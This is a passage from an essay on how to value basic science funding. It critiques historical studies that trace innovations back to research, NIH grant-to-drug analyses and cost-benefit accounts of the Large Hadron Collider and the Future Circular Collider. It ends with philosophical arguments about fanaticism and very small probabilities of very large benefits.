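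They classified about 70% of the key events as "nonmission" research, meaning research done for the sake of knowledge without special regard for its use. About 20% were research for a particular application, and the rest were development. Nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before each innovation.

Most accounts attribute the disagreement between the two studies to how far back they looked. The TRACES figures can be used to estimate how much difference that made. Twenty years before the innovations, 70% of the nonmission events had already happened, but only 38% of the applied research events had. Out of every 100 events in the full history, a count of only the last 20 years would therefore include 21 nonmission events (0.70 × 30), about 12 applied ones (0.20 × 62), and up to 10 in development. The nonmission share would fall from 70% to about 49% (21 / 43), still far above the other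 study's 0.3%.

Other choices must explain the rest. Hindsight mostly covered improvements to existing kinds of weapon, while TRACES covered new technologies, which probably owe more to recent science. The definitions differed too. Hindsight's teams separated basic research on an assigned problem from undirected research, whereas TRACES gave a separate team for each innovation wide discretion over what counted as nonmission. Each study's findings also suited its sponsor. The Defense Department learned that work on defence problems produces weapons, and the NSF learned that the kind of research it funds lies behind modern technology.

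### Heart and lung medicine

In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson said that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time to "zero in on the targets". Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two medical researchers, feared that the government would apply the lessons of weapons development to medicine. They asked physicians to name the most important clinical advances of the previous 30 years in treating the heart, blood vessels and lungs, and had specialists vote for the top ten. With the help of consultants, they then examined about 4,000 articles and picked out the key ones.

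Their paper, published in *Science* in 1976, reported that 41% of the work essential to the advances had no clinical aim when researchers did it, and that 62% of the key articles described basic research. The second figure became famous, but the first is closer to what basic science usually means. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if it looked for the mechanism behind an effect, even when the researcher was trying to cure a disease. Much of the difference is therefore use-inspired research. The 41% may be too low. Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010), an essay by a supporter of animal research, observes that Comroe and Dripps counted a study as clinical if its author even mentioned an interest in a disease.

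Richard Smith, later the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, called Comroe and Dripps's study unscientific in 1987. They had not explained how they chose the 40 physicians, how many specialists replied, or how they combined the votes. Speaking of Research considers these minor flaws that a repeat study could fix.

Three British researchers tried to follow the original method as closely as possible, using the care of newborn babies as their field, but they could not repeat it from the published description (Mason, Green and Grant, 2001, *Factors that lead to advances in neonatal intensive care*). In *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), they replaced the expert readers with a count of citations. They began with recent papers on five advances, such as mechanical ventilation, and kept the most-cited 5%. They then collected the papers these cited, again kept the top 5%,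 and repeated the process for earlier generations of papers. About 17 years back, only 2% to 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance.

This result is no more reliable than the one it was meant to test. Grant and colleagues classified each paper by the journal that published it, so a laboratory study in a clinical journal counted as clinical. They classified about 40% of the papers as "unknown". The Speaking of Research essay reports that Grant later called the classification "too crude", and the 2003 report cautions against reading too much into the figures. But Grant and colleagues were right that Comroe and Dripps's study was too weak a basis for spending decisions.

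| Study | What the researchers traced | How far back | What they called basic | Share that was basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 20 military systems | To 1945 | Research with no assigned problem | 0.3% of events |
| TRACES | 5 innovations | To the 1850s | Research for knowledge, without special regard for use | About 70% of events |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | No fixed limit | Research into mechanisms, whatever its purpose | 62% of key articles |
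| Grant and colleagues | 5 advances in the care of newborns | About 17 years | Papers in basic-science journals | 2% to 21% of papers |

Even a perfect version of these studies would not supply the probability that an expected-value calculation needs. Suppose a field has produced 100,000 basic papers and 20,000 clinical ones, and that 300 of the basic papers and 200 of the clinical ones were essential to its great advances. Tracing the advances back would show that 60% of the essential papers were basic, but a basic paper had only a 0.3% chance of being essential, compared with 1% for a clinical paper. A funder who saw only the 60% might put more money into basic research, although in this example a clinical paper was more than three times as likely to be essential.

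### Following promising findings forward

Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues instead traced research forward to its uses in a 2003 paper in the *American Journal of Medicine*. They searched leading basic-science journals, such as *Nature*, *Cell* and *Science*, for papers from 1979 to 1983 that clearly claimed a finding could lead to a new treatment or way of preventing disease. They found 101. By 2002, researchers had tested 27 of these findings in randomised trials, and 19 had at least one favourable trial. Five had led to a treatment licensed for clinical use, and doctors widely used only one of those treatments.

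Critics of basic research cite these numbers. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, for example, uses the study to question how often basic research leads to useful treatments. The study avoids the main fault of success stories because it includes the failures, and it is a useful corrective to the promises scientists make in their papers. In the study, five of the 101 findings that looked most promising reached the clinic within two decades, which is good reason to be sceptical when a grant applicant promises a cure.

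But a 1% chance of a widely used treatment may be well worth paying for, depending on what the research costs and how valuable the treatment is. The study also began with papers that predicted a medical use, so it tests whether scientists can foresee the uses of their findings and largely misses the uses that nobody foresaw. A study of this kind would have left out Brock's description of a bacterium from a hot spring, which predicted no medical use.

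### From grants to patents to drugs

Computers let analysts trace research on a much larger scale. Scientists name their grants in their papers, patents cite papers, and American regulators keep a list of the patents that cover each drug. An analyst can join these records to follow a chain from a grant to a drug without asking anyone's opinion of which discoveries mattered.

In 2017 Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat linked more than 365,000 grants that the NIH made between 1980 and 2007 to later patents. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, while about 30% produced a paper that a patent later cited. Most of the link between NIH research and patents was therefore indirect, through companies and other inventors who read the results. Patents were about as likely to cite work from basic grants as from applied ones. This is better evidence for basic biomedical research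 than Comroe and Dripps had, because the sample includes grants that led to no patents. However, it covers only one agency, whose mission is health, and a patent doesn't show that patients benefited.

The same three economists and Matt Clancy returned to the data in 2025, when the White House proposed cutting the NIH budget by about 40%. They asked which drugs drew on research that a smaller NIH would not have funded. They used reviewers' scores from 1980 to 2007 to identify the lowest-ranked 40% of grants, which they called at-risk (Clancy, *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*). They then looked for links between these grants and 557 drugs that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023 (Good Science Project, *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?*, 2025).

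The figures, as Particle.news' *Science Study Links Over Half of New Drugs to NIH Research* gives them, depend on what counts as a link:

| Link between the drug's patents and the research | Any NIH grant | At-risk grants |
|---|---|---|
| A patent cites a paper from the grant | 59.4% of drugs | 51.4% of drugs |
| A patent acknowledges the grant's support | 7.1% of drugs | 2.5% of drugs |

Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut* lists the leukaemia treatment Gleevec and the HIV drug Truvada among the drugs linked to at-risk grants. In MIT News's *How federal research support has helped create life changing medicines*, one of the researchers says that more than half of the drugs approved since 2000 "are connected to" NIH research that the cut would probably have eliminated.

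It is accurate to call these drugs "connected to" at-risk research, but that means much less than "dependent on" it. Patents cite many papers, some of them only as background. Suppose a drug's patents cite work from four NIH grants, and each grant has an independent 40% chance of being at-risk. The chance that at least one is at-risk is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. In the actual data, 87% (51.4 / 59.4) of the drugs with any cited link to the NIH also had a link to at-risk research. So the 51.4% could arise even if all of those drugs would have reached patients without the at-risk grants. Mousa and Gilbert cite a broader result, that every new drug introduced between 2010 and 2016 relied on federally funded basic research. Because this holds for every drug, it can't be used to tell which research the drugs needed.

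The direct links are fewer but more informative. About 40 of the 557 drugs had patents that acknowledged NIH support, and about 14 of those (35%) had patents that acknowledged an at-risk grant. That share is not far below the 40% of grants that were at risk. If reviewers had been good at picking out the research that leads to drugs, the at-risk grants should have done much worse. This is some evidence that the marginal return on NIH grants is close to the average, though 14 drugs is a small sample and a drug's patents can acknowledge several grants. The study also leaves out vaccines and biologics. Biologics include antibodies and many of the most valuable recent medicines.

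None of these links shows what would have happened without the money. Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Joshua Graff Zivin addressed this more directly in a 2019 paper. NIH institutes choose applications partly by their rank within a review panel, so an application's success can depend on which others its panel happened to read. Some research areas therefore receive more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. These areas later produced about 2.7 more company patents for each additional $10 million. Mousa and Gilbert describe a similar test that uses American college football. Universities whose teams do unexpectedly well have extra money, and when they spend it on research proposals that had narrowly missed out, the projects yield publications and patents. Both tests support the claim that research money causes inventions, but neither measures how much the inventions were worth to the public.

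### The linear model

Flexner's account of radio fits what historians call the linear model of innovation, in which basic research comes first, applied research draws on it, and development turns the result into a product. Many people associate the model with Bush. Mousa and Gilbert still argue this way when they write that a new technology needs basic research before anyone can usefully fund its development.

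Flexner's low opinion of Marconi is hard to reconcile with the later history of radio, in which commercial engineering led to discoveries in basic science. In 1901 Marconi reported receiving a signal across the Atlantic. Physicists had expected radio waves to travel in straight lines and so to miss a receiver beyond the curve of the Earth. The following year Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside separately proposed that an electrically conducting layer high in the atmosphere was reflecting the waves, and in 1924 Edward Appleton confirmed that the layer existed. In the early 1930s Karl Jansky of Bell Telephone Laboratories was looking for the sources of static on transatlantic telephone calls and found that some of it came from the Milky Way, a discovery that began radio astronomy.

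Steam engines also came before thermodynamics, as Ridley argues, and some inventions go unexplained for a very long time. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Hindsight's final report tests the linear model more systematically. Under that model, most of the necessary knowledge should exist before development begins, but 41% of the events behind the Lance missile and 60% of those behind Minuteman II came after development had started. The Defense Department had approved Lance on the assurance that the science and technology were already available.

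Flexner was less rigid than the people who quote him. He wrote that practical difficulties often prompt theoretical work, and gave Pasteur's research on brewing as an example. He also noted that mathematicians developed probability theory because they were interested in gambling, and that insurance and much of physics came to depend on it.

These cases disprove the linear model as a general rule, but some valuable inventions did need knowledge that nobody had produced for the purpose. Radio needed Maxwell's theory, at least as a guide to what to look for, and the cheap, automatic form of PCR needed an enzyme from a hot spring or a similar place. A defender of basic science can rely on this weaker claim, but it doesn't establish how often technology depends on earlier basic research, which seems to vary a great deal between fields.

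The critics' cases matter more for how a calculation divides the credit. Suppose PCR has been worth $10 billion and needed Brock's bacterium, the Cincinnati team's enzyme and Mullis's idea. Advocates of each can claim the whole $10 billion, and the claims add up to $30 billion. Flexner's way of giving Maxwell and Hertz nearly all the credit for radio avoids the double counting, but only by assuming the engineering cost nothing. A funder needs to know how much later or worse the invention would have been without each step. Without Brock's bacterium, PCR might just have been laborious for a few years.

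## Valuing a laboratory whose discoveries have no known use

Nobody has yet found a use for the Higgs boson, so there is no invention to trace back to its discovery. This makes the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the machine physicists used to find it, a hard case for anyone who defends basic science by its payoffs. The LHC collides beams of protons travelling in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva, so that physicists can study the debris. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built it between 1993 and 2008, and the Higgs discovery followed in 2012.

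Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, tried to work out whether the collider was worth its cost. They estimated the monetary gain to each group that benefits while it runs. To avoid guessing how its discoveries might be used, they set the value of all future uses of the physics at zero.

### The accounts, line by line

The accounts run from 1993 to 2025, in euros of 2013, with a discount rate of 3%.

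| Line | € billion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | −13.5 | Building, upgrading and running the collider and its four main experiments |
| Publications | 0.3 | Work by outside scientists who build on LHC papers |
| Training | 5.5 | Extra lifetime pay of students and young researchers |
| Technology | 5.4 | Suppliers' extra profits, and savings from free software |
| Visitors and media | 2.1 | Time and money people spend on visits, websites and news |
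| Value to the public | 3.2 | What people would pay for the discoveries, apart from any use |
| Net gain | 2.9 | |

The cost leaves out scientists' pay, dismantling the machine, and accidents, including the catastrophes some people have feared from colliders. It includes only 10% of CERN's administrative overheads, because CERN would have had to pay most of them anyway. Florio and colleagues report that the LHC would still break even if that share were 75%.

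The cost-benefit analysis of the Large Hadron Collider leaves out scientists' pay because it assumes that a paper is worth what it costs to produce, so the pay and the value of the papers cancel out. The only remaining benefit from the papers is the later work of outsiders who cite or download them, valued at €277 million. But if a paper is worth its authors' salaries whatever it reports, a paper reporting the discovery of the Higgs is worth no more than one reporting a failed search that took as long.

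Training is the largest benefit. About 36,800 students and young researchers will have passed through the LHC by 2025. In a survey of 384 current and former ones, those who already had jobs thought the experience had raised their pay by an average of 9.3%. Florio and colleagues added 2.5 percentage points because some trainees move into better-paid industries, and applied the 11.8% total to a 40-year career.

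The technology figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the Large Hadron Collider to 2025 and beyond* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2015). Suppliers account for a little over a third of it. Older surveys of CERN's suppliers suggested that each euro of high-tech orders led to about €3 of extra sales to other customers, because the companies had learned from the work. At a typical profit margin of 13.1%, that is about 39 cents of profit per euro of orders.

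The other 62% comes from two programs that CERN gives away. ROOT analyses large data sets and had about 25,000 users outside physics in 2013, mostly in finance. Florio and colleagues assumed that it saves each of them about €1,500 a year, though they note that anyone who could have used R, a free statistics program, saves nothing. GEANT4 simulates particles passing through matter, and medical researchers use it to study radiation damage to DNA. Florio and colleagues valued GEANT4 at what users would have spent writing such a program themselves, with a central estimate of €2.8 billion.

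For visitors, they counted travel costs and time. For the media, they assumed that half a billion people spent two minutes each on news of the LHC and valued that time at €17 an hour, which comes to about €280 million. Presumably most of those people would otherwise have read other news and enjoyed it about as much.

### What the 90% covers

Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Florio and colleagues gave 19 of them a range instead of a single value. The number of trainees, for example, could be up to 15% above or below the central estimate, and the saving from GEANT4 could differ from its estimate by up to 30%. A computer then picked a value for each input at random, worked out the net gain, and repeated this 10,000 times. Benefits exceeded costs in about 91% of the runs. The average net gain was €2.9 billion, with €1.20 of benefits per euro spent.

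The internal rate of return, the discount rate at which benefits equal costs, was 4.7%. At the 5% discount rate that Jones and Summers used for American research as a whole, the LHC's costs would slightly exceed its benefits.

The 91% depends on the method being right, and three of its biggest assumptions are open to doubt. One is that the LHC causes the salary premium. Offer and Lahav (2023), in *The Social Value of Dark Energy*, point out that CERN may select unusually able people who would have earned more anyway. They add that a high salary measures a worker's value to society only if pay matches that value, which is doubtful in parts of finance. In 2025, 95% of 982 CERN alumni said that their time there had helped their careers, according to AlphaGalileo's *New study highlights CERN’s socio-economic contributions as a global research hub*, but they had little way of knowing how they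 would have done elsewhere.

The GEANT4 figure of €2.8 billion is also suspect. It is 80 times the cost of developing the program up to 2013, which CERN staff put at about €35 million. About 50 research centres, space agencies and companies used the program routinely, and without CERN they would surely have shared a program or bought one. The third doubtful assumption is the value to the public, which is based on a survey of students.

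| Change to the accounts | Net gain (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 |
| Half of the training benefit would have come anyway | about 0.2 |
| GEANT4's users would have shared the cost of one such program | about 0.1 |
| The value to the public is zero | −0.3 |

Any one of these changes would eliminate all or nearly all of the gain, and all three together would produce a loss of nearly €6 billion. The random draws could not show this because they varied the inputs within their ranges of uncertainty but kept the method fixed.

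Florio and colleagues also make a large omission on the other side by valuing the future uses of the physics at zero. They do this because nobody can estimate those uses, and they describe any that do appear as a bonus for later generations. They think their remaining errors mostly understate the benefits, but this is harder to accept because their other estimates are less cautious.

### What the physics itself contributes

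About two thirds of the benefits come from training people and from technology. A country could get these benefits from many large technical projects, but the accounts compare building the LHC only with not building it.

If the same €13.5 billion had built a fusion laboratory that trained as many people, taught suppliers as much and gave away equally useful software, both projects would have produced the same €10.9 billion in benefits from training and technology. The LHC would then be the better choice only if its other benefits, worth €5.6 billion, exceeded the fusion laboratory's other benefits.

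A physicist could reply that particle physics is unusually good at producing these by-products. The LHC's experiments record about a gigabyte of data every second, and CERN needed software that no company sold. An extreme scientific goal may well push engineers further than an ordinary one would. But the defender has to show that the LHC produces more by-products per euro than its rivals, and the study makes no such comparison. The study recommends its method for choosing between competing projects. If training and spillovers grow roughly in line with spending, as the supplier calculation assumes, that choice will mostly depend on what each project is for.

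So the argument for this particular machine comes down largely to what people would pay for knowledge they will never use.

### Existence value

Economists use the term existence value for the worth people place on something they will never use. Someone may be glad that blue whales survive, for example, without ever expecting to see one. In the 1960s, environmental economists began to argue that a government should count existence value when deciding whether to protect a species or a valley. Florio and colleagues extended the idea to physics, although people pay for a collider to find out what exists rather than to preserve something they know exists.

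Existence value differs from option value, which is what people would pay to keep a possible future use open, but the two are hard to separate in practice. A person who offers €10 for the LHC may be curious about the origin of mass or vaguely hope that the Higgs will one day lead to a cure. Florio and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may mix the two, in which case the €3.2 billion includes some of the value of future uses they meant to leave out.

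Existence value has no market price, so contingent valuation estimates it by asking people what they would pay. In 1993, a panel that included Kenneth Arrow recommended conducting these surveys in person and asking people to vote yes or no on a stated price.

### What 1,022 students said they would pay

Catalano, Florio and Giffoni (2016), in *Willingness to Pay for Basic Research*, applied the method to the LHC. Interviewers questioned 1,022 students at five universities in Italy, Spain, France and Britain. About a third were studying a scientific subject, and 52% had heard of the LHC before. Each student read a shortened Wikipedia article about the collider and then considered two ways of paying for it:

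| Offer | Answers |
|---|---|
| €30, once | Yes 14%, no 49%, don't know 37% |
| A yearly tax for 30 years | €0: 27%; €0.50: 8%; €1: 22%; €2: 43% |

Catalano and colleagues estimated from the answers about a single payment that students were willing to pay an average of €7.70 each, after dropping 282 who had no clear opinion. Richer students and those who thought research was important were more willing to pay.

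The cost-benefit study used the yearly answers instead. It assumed that 73% of university-educated adults in CERN's member countries would pay an average of about €1.37 a year for 30 years, or €41 in all, and that everyone else there would pay nothing. It then added 21% for people in other countries. Some of these assumptions are cautious, since people without degrees may also care about physics, and many students might have offered more than €2 if the interviewers had allowed it.

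But the estimate depends heavily on which question is used. The €41 comes to about €30 per graduate when those unwilling to pay are included, nearly four times the €7.70 from the other question. Using €7.70 instead would cut the value to the public from €3.2 billion to about €0.8 billion, and the LHC's net gain to about €0.5 billion.

The standard objection to contingent valuation is that the answers are hypothetical, and nobody in this survey had to pay anything. The answers were also not very consistent. At a 3% discount rate, €2 a year for 30 years is worth about €39 today, yet 43% of students accepted the yearly payments and only 14% accepted a single payment of €30. Most had no income of their own, so a tax paid mainly later may have felt easier. Before hearing any prices, 335 students said they would not contribute to the LHC's research. When the interviewers offered the yearly amounts,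 156 of them said they would pay something, and 80 picked the largest sum.

People's answers also tend to change very little with the size of the benefit. In an American survey from the early 1990s, people said they would pay an average of about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. They seem to have been expressing sympathy for birds, or choosing a sum that felt like a decent donation. The collider survey asked every student about the same machine, so it cannot show whether they would have offered less for a smaller one. The amounts in the survey also came from a remark by the physicist Fabiola Gianotti, later CERN's director, that the laboratory costs each taxpayer a cup of coffee a year. If the students were expressing goodwill towards science, similar surveys about a telescope, a neutron source and a polar research ship would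 count the same goodwill each time.

Later surveys covered members of the public. Offer and Lahav report that French citizens were willing to pay more for CERN than it costs them in tax, and Swiss citizens substantially more. This is better evidence of public support for the LHC than the students' answers. But both results are averages, and many people, like Carl with the telescope, would pay little or nothing.

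### The case for leaving the sum undone

Offer, an economic historian, and Lahav, an astrophysicist, think this kind of accounting misses the point of such science. Their example is the Dark Energy Survey, which Lahav helped to lead. It cost about $100 million and mapped 300 million galaxies from a telescope in Chile to measure whatever is making the universe expand faster and faster. So far the results agree with a constant that Einstein proposed in 1917, though many of the scientists had hoped for a surprise.

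Offer and Lahav argue that cost-benefit analysis includes what is measurable and leaves out the main attraction, the chance of finding something nobody expected. They doubt that discounting makes sense for payoffs so remote and vague, and they note that the estimated value of training depends heavily on the discount rate. Funders don't seem to rely on the method. NASA's chief economist told Offer that, in the economist's experience, the agency had never used the method as an important argument. Florio himself has written that cost-benefit analysis will never be the core argument for spending taxes on science.

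They think society pays for astrophysics for much the same reasons it pays for museums, parks and cathedrals. Robert Wilson defended Fermilab in a similar way. They also suggest that astronomers may be scouting territory for artificial minds that will one day leave the Earth, which would be a practical payoff, though an extremely speculative one.

Offer and Lahav's objections to particular lines of the LHC accounts are convincing. Their alternative explains why governments pay for astrophysics but does little to help them decide how much to pay. A $100 million survey and a $10 billion space telescope both satisfy a wish to understand the heavens, and a funder has to know whether the second is worth a hundred of the first. Offer and Lahav say that the best predictor of how much astrophysics a country will do is how much it did last year. That is probably right, but it can't justify last year's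 budget or help a funder decide whether to build a machine that costs far more than anything before it.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

In 1993 the United States had to decide whether to keep funding such a machine, the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned 87-kilometre ring under Texas with nearly three times the LHC's energy. Its estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to $12 billion, according to Catalano and colleagues, and Congress cancelled it after spending about $2 billion. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls that many physicists at Fermilab were still quietly sad about it when she arrived as a student a few years later.

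A project that returns €1.20 per euro can absorb a cost increase of about 20%, and the Super Collider's cost had risen by 170%. Some of the extra money would have come back as benefits, because higher spending means more contracts and trainees. But on the LHC figures, an extra euro of high-tech orders brings suppliers only 39 cents of profit, so the added benefits don't cover an overrun.

By 1993, the useful comparison was between the $10 billion still to pay and the benefits still to come, regardless of the original estimate or the $2 billion already spent. Later events somewhat favour Congress's decision to cancel the Super Collider. Physicists at CERN found the Higgs 19 years later, and Americans learned about it at the same time as everyone else, for a small fraction of what the Super Collider would have cost them. The country lost an earlier discovery, perhaps by about a decade, along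 with the training and contracts. It also lost the chance to find things that the LHC cannot, though nobody knows whether a more powerful machine would have found any.

### The Future Circular Collider

CERN now wants to build the Future Circular Collider, a ring about 91 kilometres around. It would first collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, and a more powerful proton collider might later use the same tunnel. The first stage is mainly for precise measurements. CERN Courier reports that it would produce almost three million Higgs bosons in 15 years, which would let physicists check whether the particle behaves exactly as their theory predicts.

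The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) estimates that building the collider with four experiments would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs, excluding pay for staff at CERN and its partner institutes. A later upgrade to study the top quark, the heaviest known particle, would add 1.3 billion. CERN would spread the construction spending over about 15 years from the early 2030s.

The volume on implementation and sustainability in the same *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) estimates a net benefit of 3.95 billion francs, or 1.20 francs in total benefits per franc spent, at a discount rate of 2.8%. Those figures imply total costs of about 20 billion francs in present value, which could again rise by about 20% before exceeding the benefits. *Early-Career Researchers' Perspective on Future Colliders* (2024) describes a model with six kinds of benefit, including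 training, visitors and the public's willingness to pay. The model covers only what the analysts can predict and measure, so, as with the LHC, it assigns no value to the uses of any discovery.

The similarity of the two ratios is weak confirmation, because the same circle of researchers worked on both. The full benefit study, *Socio-economic impacts of the lepton collider-based research infrastructure* (2025), lists contributors from CERN, the University of Milan and the consultancy CSIL, the last two being where Florio and Sirtori worked. This doesn't justify dismissing the study, but a government about to commit billions should ask for an estimate from someone with no stake in the result.

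The estimate also compares building the collider with building no new one, so it shares the LHC study's main weakness. A minister would want to know what the same money could do in other laboratories. China has considered a similar machine, and if it built one, Europeans could read the results for free.

Construction would cost each of the roughly 530 million inhabitants of CERN's member countries about 29 francs, or 2 francs a year for 15 years. The yearly figure sounds small and is the amount the students chose most often when asked about yearly payments, but the total is several times the €7.70 they offered as a single payment. By-products would cover part of the cost, so the public would not have to value the laboratory's existence at the full amount, but a supporter can't rely on the comparison with a cup of coffee alone.

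Some critics doubt that the physics is promising enough. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in the *New York Times* in 2019 that physicists had good reason to expect the LHC to find the Higgs, but have no comparable prediction for a larger machine. David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, asked that year how much the extra knowledge would benefit humanity, and said that governments had to draw a line somewhere. Hossenfelder's objection does more damage to an expected-value case because it lowers the probability of a discovery as well as casting doubt on its value. It has less force against the first stage, since precise measurements of the Higgs are informative whether or not they agree with the theory. But as the Dark Energy Survey found, a precise confirmation may please the public less than a new particle would.

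The CERN Council, in which the member countries vote, has reviewed the feasibility study and let the work continue. AlphaGalileo's *CERN Council reviews feasibility study for a next-generation collider* reports that the Council also asked for more work on the environmental impact, reducing the uncertainty about costs, and securing the money. *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, May 2026) described the science as settled but not the funding. Canelli, who supports the project, wrote in July that construction was far from guaranteed. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported that in late October CERN still faced difficult negotiations over about €16 billion.

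## Weighing a very small chance of a very large benefit

Weighing a very small chance of a very large benefit would justify almost any research, because nobody can prove that a project has no chance of leading to something enormous. A supporter of a new collider, for example, can concede that the physics looks unpromising and still argue for building it. Suppose the machine costs 20 billion francs and has a one in a million chance of leading to a technology worth 30 quadrillion. The expected benefit is 30 billion francs, so by this reasoning the collider is worth building. If a critic puts the chance at one in a billion, the supporter can imagine a technology worth a thousand times more, which leaves the expected benefit unchanged.

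The collider in this example has a very small chance of producing a very large benefit. A funder has to ask whether it should support such a project if the estimates of the chance and the benefit are right, and whether anyone could know that they are right.

### Pascal's wager

The argument has the same form as one that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal made in the 17th century for living as if God exists. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, put it in modern terms. Someone who wagers for God gains infinite happiness if God exists, and otherwise gains or loses some finite amount *f*. If *p* is the probability that God exists, the expected value of wagering is

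*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f* = ∞

for any *p* above zero. Not wagering has only a finite expected value. So it doesn't matter how small *p* is.

If the reward is infinite, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager also has an infinite expected value, as does anything else that might end in wagering, so the argument fails to single out wagering as the best choice. Research avoids this problem because it promises only finite benefits, but the wager doesn't need an infinite reward either. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal has a finite number of readers, so one of them gives God's existence the lowest probability above zero, and a large enough finite reward would persuade even that reader. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, finds the finite version in a 1638 book by the English theologian William Chillingworth, who asked what man would not spend a penny on "any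 little hope" of gaining a hundred thousand pounds. There were 240 pence in a pound, so the penny is a good bet if the chance is better than one in 24 million.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a story in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is therefore 100 days, and the money is worth one day to him, so he hands it over. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more days, just as the collider's supporter answered the critic's doubts by promising a larger benefit.

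### Fanaticism and the cost of rejecting it

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has an example closer to science funding. A donor has $2,000. One charity would spend it on bed nets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other does speculative research on computing with positronium, an exotic kind of matter that may be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that this donation, and only this donation, would make it possible for minds to run on such computers and live happily for ever. The chance might be one in 10^100, a number larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. By expected value, the donor should still fund the research, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing and someone will die of malaria.

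Fanaticism is the view that for any certain benefit, and any probability above zero, some finite benefit is large enough that the small chance of it is better than the certain one. Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson accepts it, partly because people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one survey, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. His main reason is that anyone who rejects fanaticism must also reject principles that are harder to give up.

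*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he then offers 100 years with a probability of 99.8%. Each further swap also multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 swaps, her chance of living any longer is less than one in 10^21, and she dies that night.

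If each swap is the improvement it appears to be, and "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, then the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism. To avoid this conclusion, she must refuse one of the swaps. At that point she would not give up a thousandth of her chance for any number of extra years. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and they find it implausible too.

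Another argument relies on events that the chooser can't affect. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, gives a simple version. Suppose a safe option saves one life for certain and a risky one has a 4% chance of saving 33. On a distant planet, people face a gamble of their own. In the cases where the risky option would succeed, nobody there survives. Otherwise the number of survivors there is anything from 1 to 32, each with a probability of 3%. The totals for the two planets are:

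| Lives saved on both planets | Probability with the safe option | Probability with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3% |
| Each number from 2 to 32 | 3% | 3% |
| 33 | 3% | 4% |

The only difference is that the risky option moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best, so it must be better for the two planets together. If events on a distant planet shouldn't affect a choice made here, the risky option is also better on its own. The same argument works for any probability. With a one in a million chance, the prize only has to be slightly more than a million lives.

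So a person who rejects fanaticism has to let remote events affect the choice. In Wilkinson's example, a donor who prefers the nets might have to study Egyptology before choosing, because her uncertainty about how well the ancient Egyptians lived could make funding the research the better option, even though her gift can't change their lives. She might even know beforehand that she would go back to preferring the nets whatever she found out.

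Fanatics have problems as well. Kosonen describes a lottery that saves two lives with a probability of 1/2, four with a probability of 1/4, eight with a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so a fanatic prefers it to any finite number of lives. If she instead holds a slightly better lottery, which saves one more life in every case, the result will still be finite, so she will then pay $100 to exchange it for the original lottery. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 now to prevent the exchange, even though she could have kept the better lottery for free. Kosonen considers the debate unsettled, and notes that we may not learn much about finite lotteries from puzzles about infinite ones. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are appealing but that nobody can satisfy them in full generality.

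A science funder can decide before philosophers settle this. The arguments show that every rule for risky choices gives some odd results, but they assume the chooser already has the probabilities. They don't show that one in 10^100 is a sensible estimate for positronium research.

### Ignoring, capping or marking down the long shot

The simplest response is to ignore very small probabilities. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating them as zero whatever is at stake, because people who follow expected value in cases like the mugger's will very probably end up poor without gaining anything. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714.

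Any outcome becomes improbable if one describes it in enough detail. Suppose a funder ignores chances below one in a million, and a biology project has 10,000 possible uses, each with a chance of one in two million. The project has about a 0.5% chance of leading to one of them, but the funder would ignore every one and value the project at nothing. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel 2023) argues more generally that some lotteries contain only improbable outcomes, none of which anyone should ignore. This problem is especially bad for a rule about basic science, which has many uses that are each unlikely. The funder could group the uses under "something useful", but then it would need a rule for grouping, and a supporter of positronium research could group outcomes too.

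Seat belts raise a similar difficulty, because wearing one is sensible even though the chance that it saves someone's life on a particular trip is tiny. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* answers that people wear seat belts to reduce their risk over all their trips, so doing so doesn't commit them to sacrifices for any one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff. A funder can likewise apply the threshold to its whole programme instead of to each grant, which helps if it makes enough grants.

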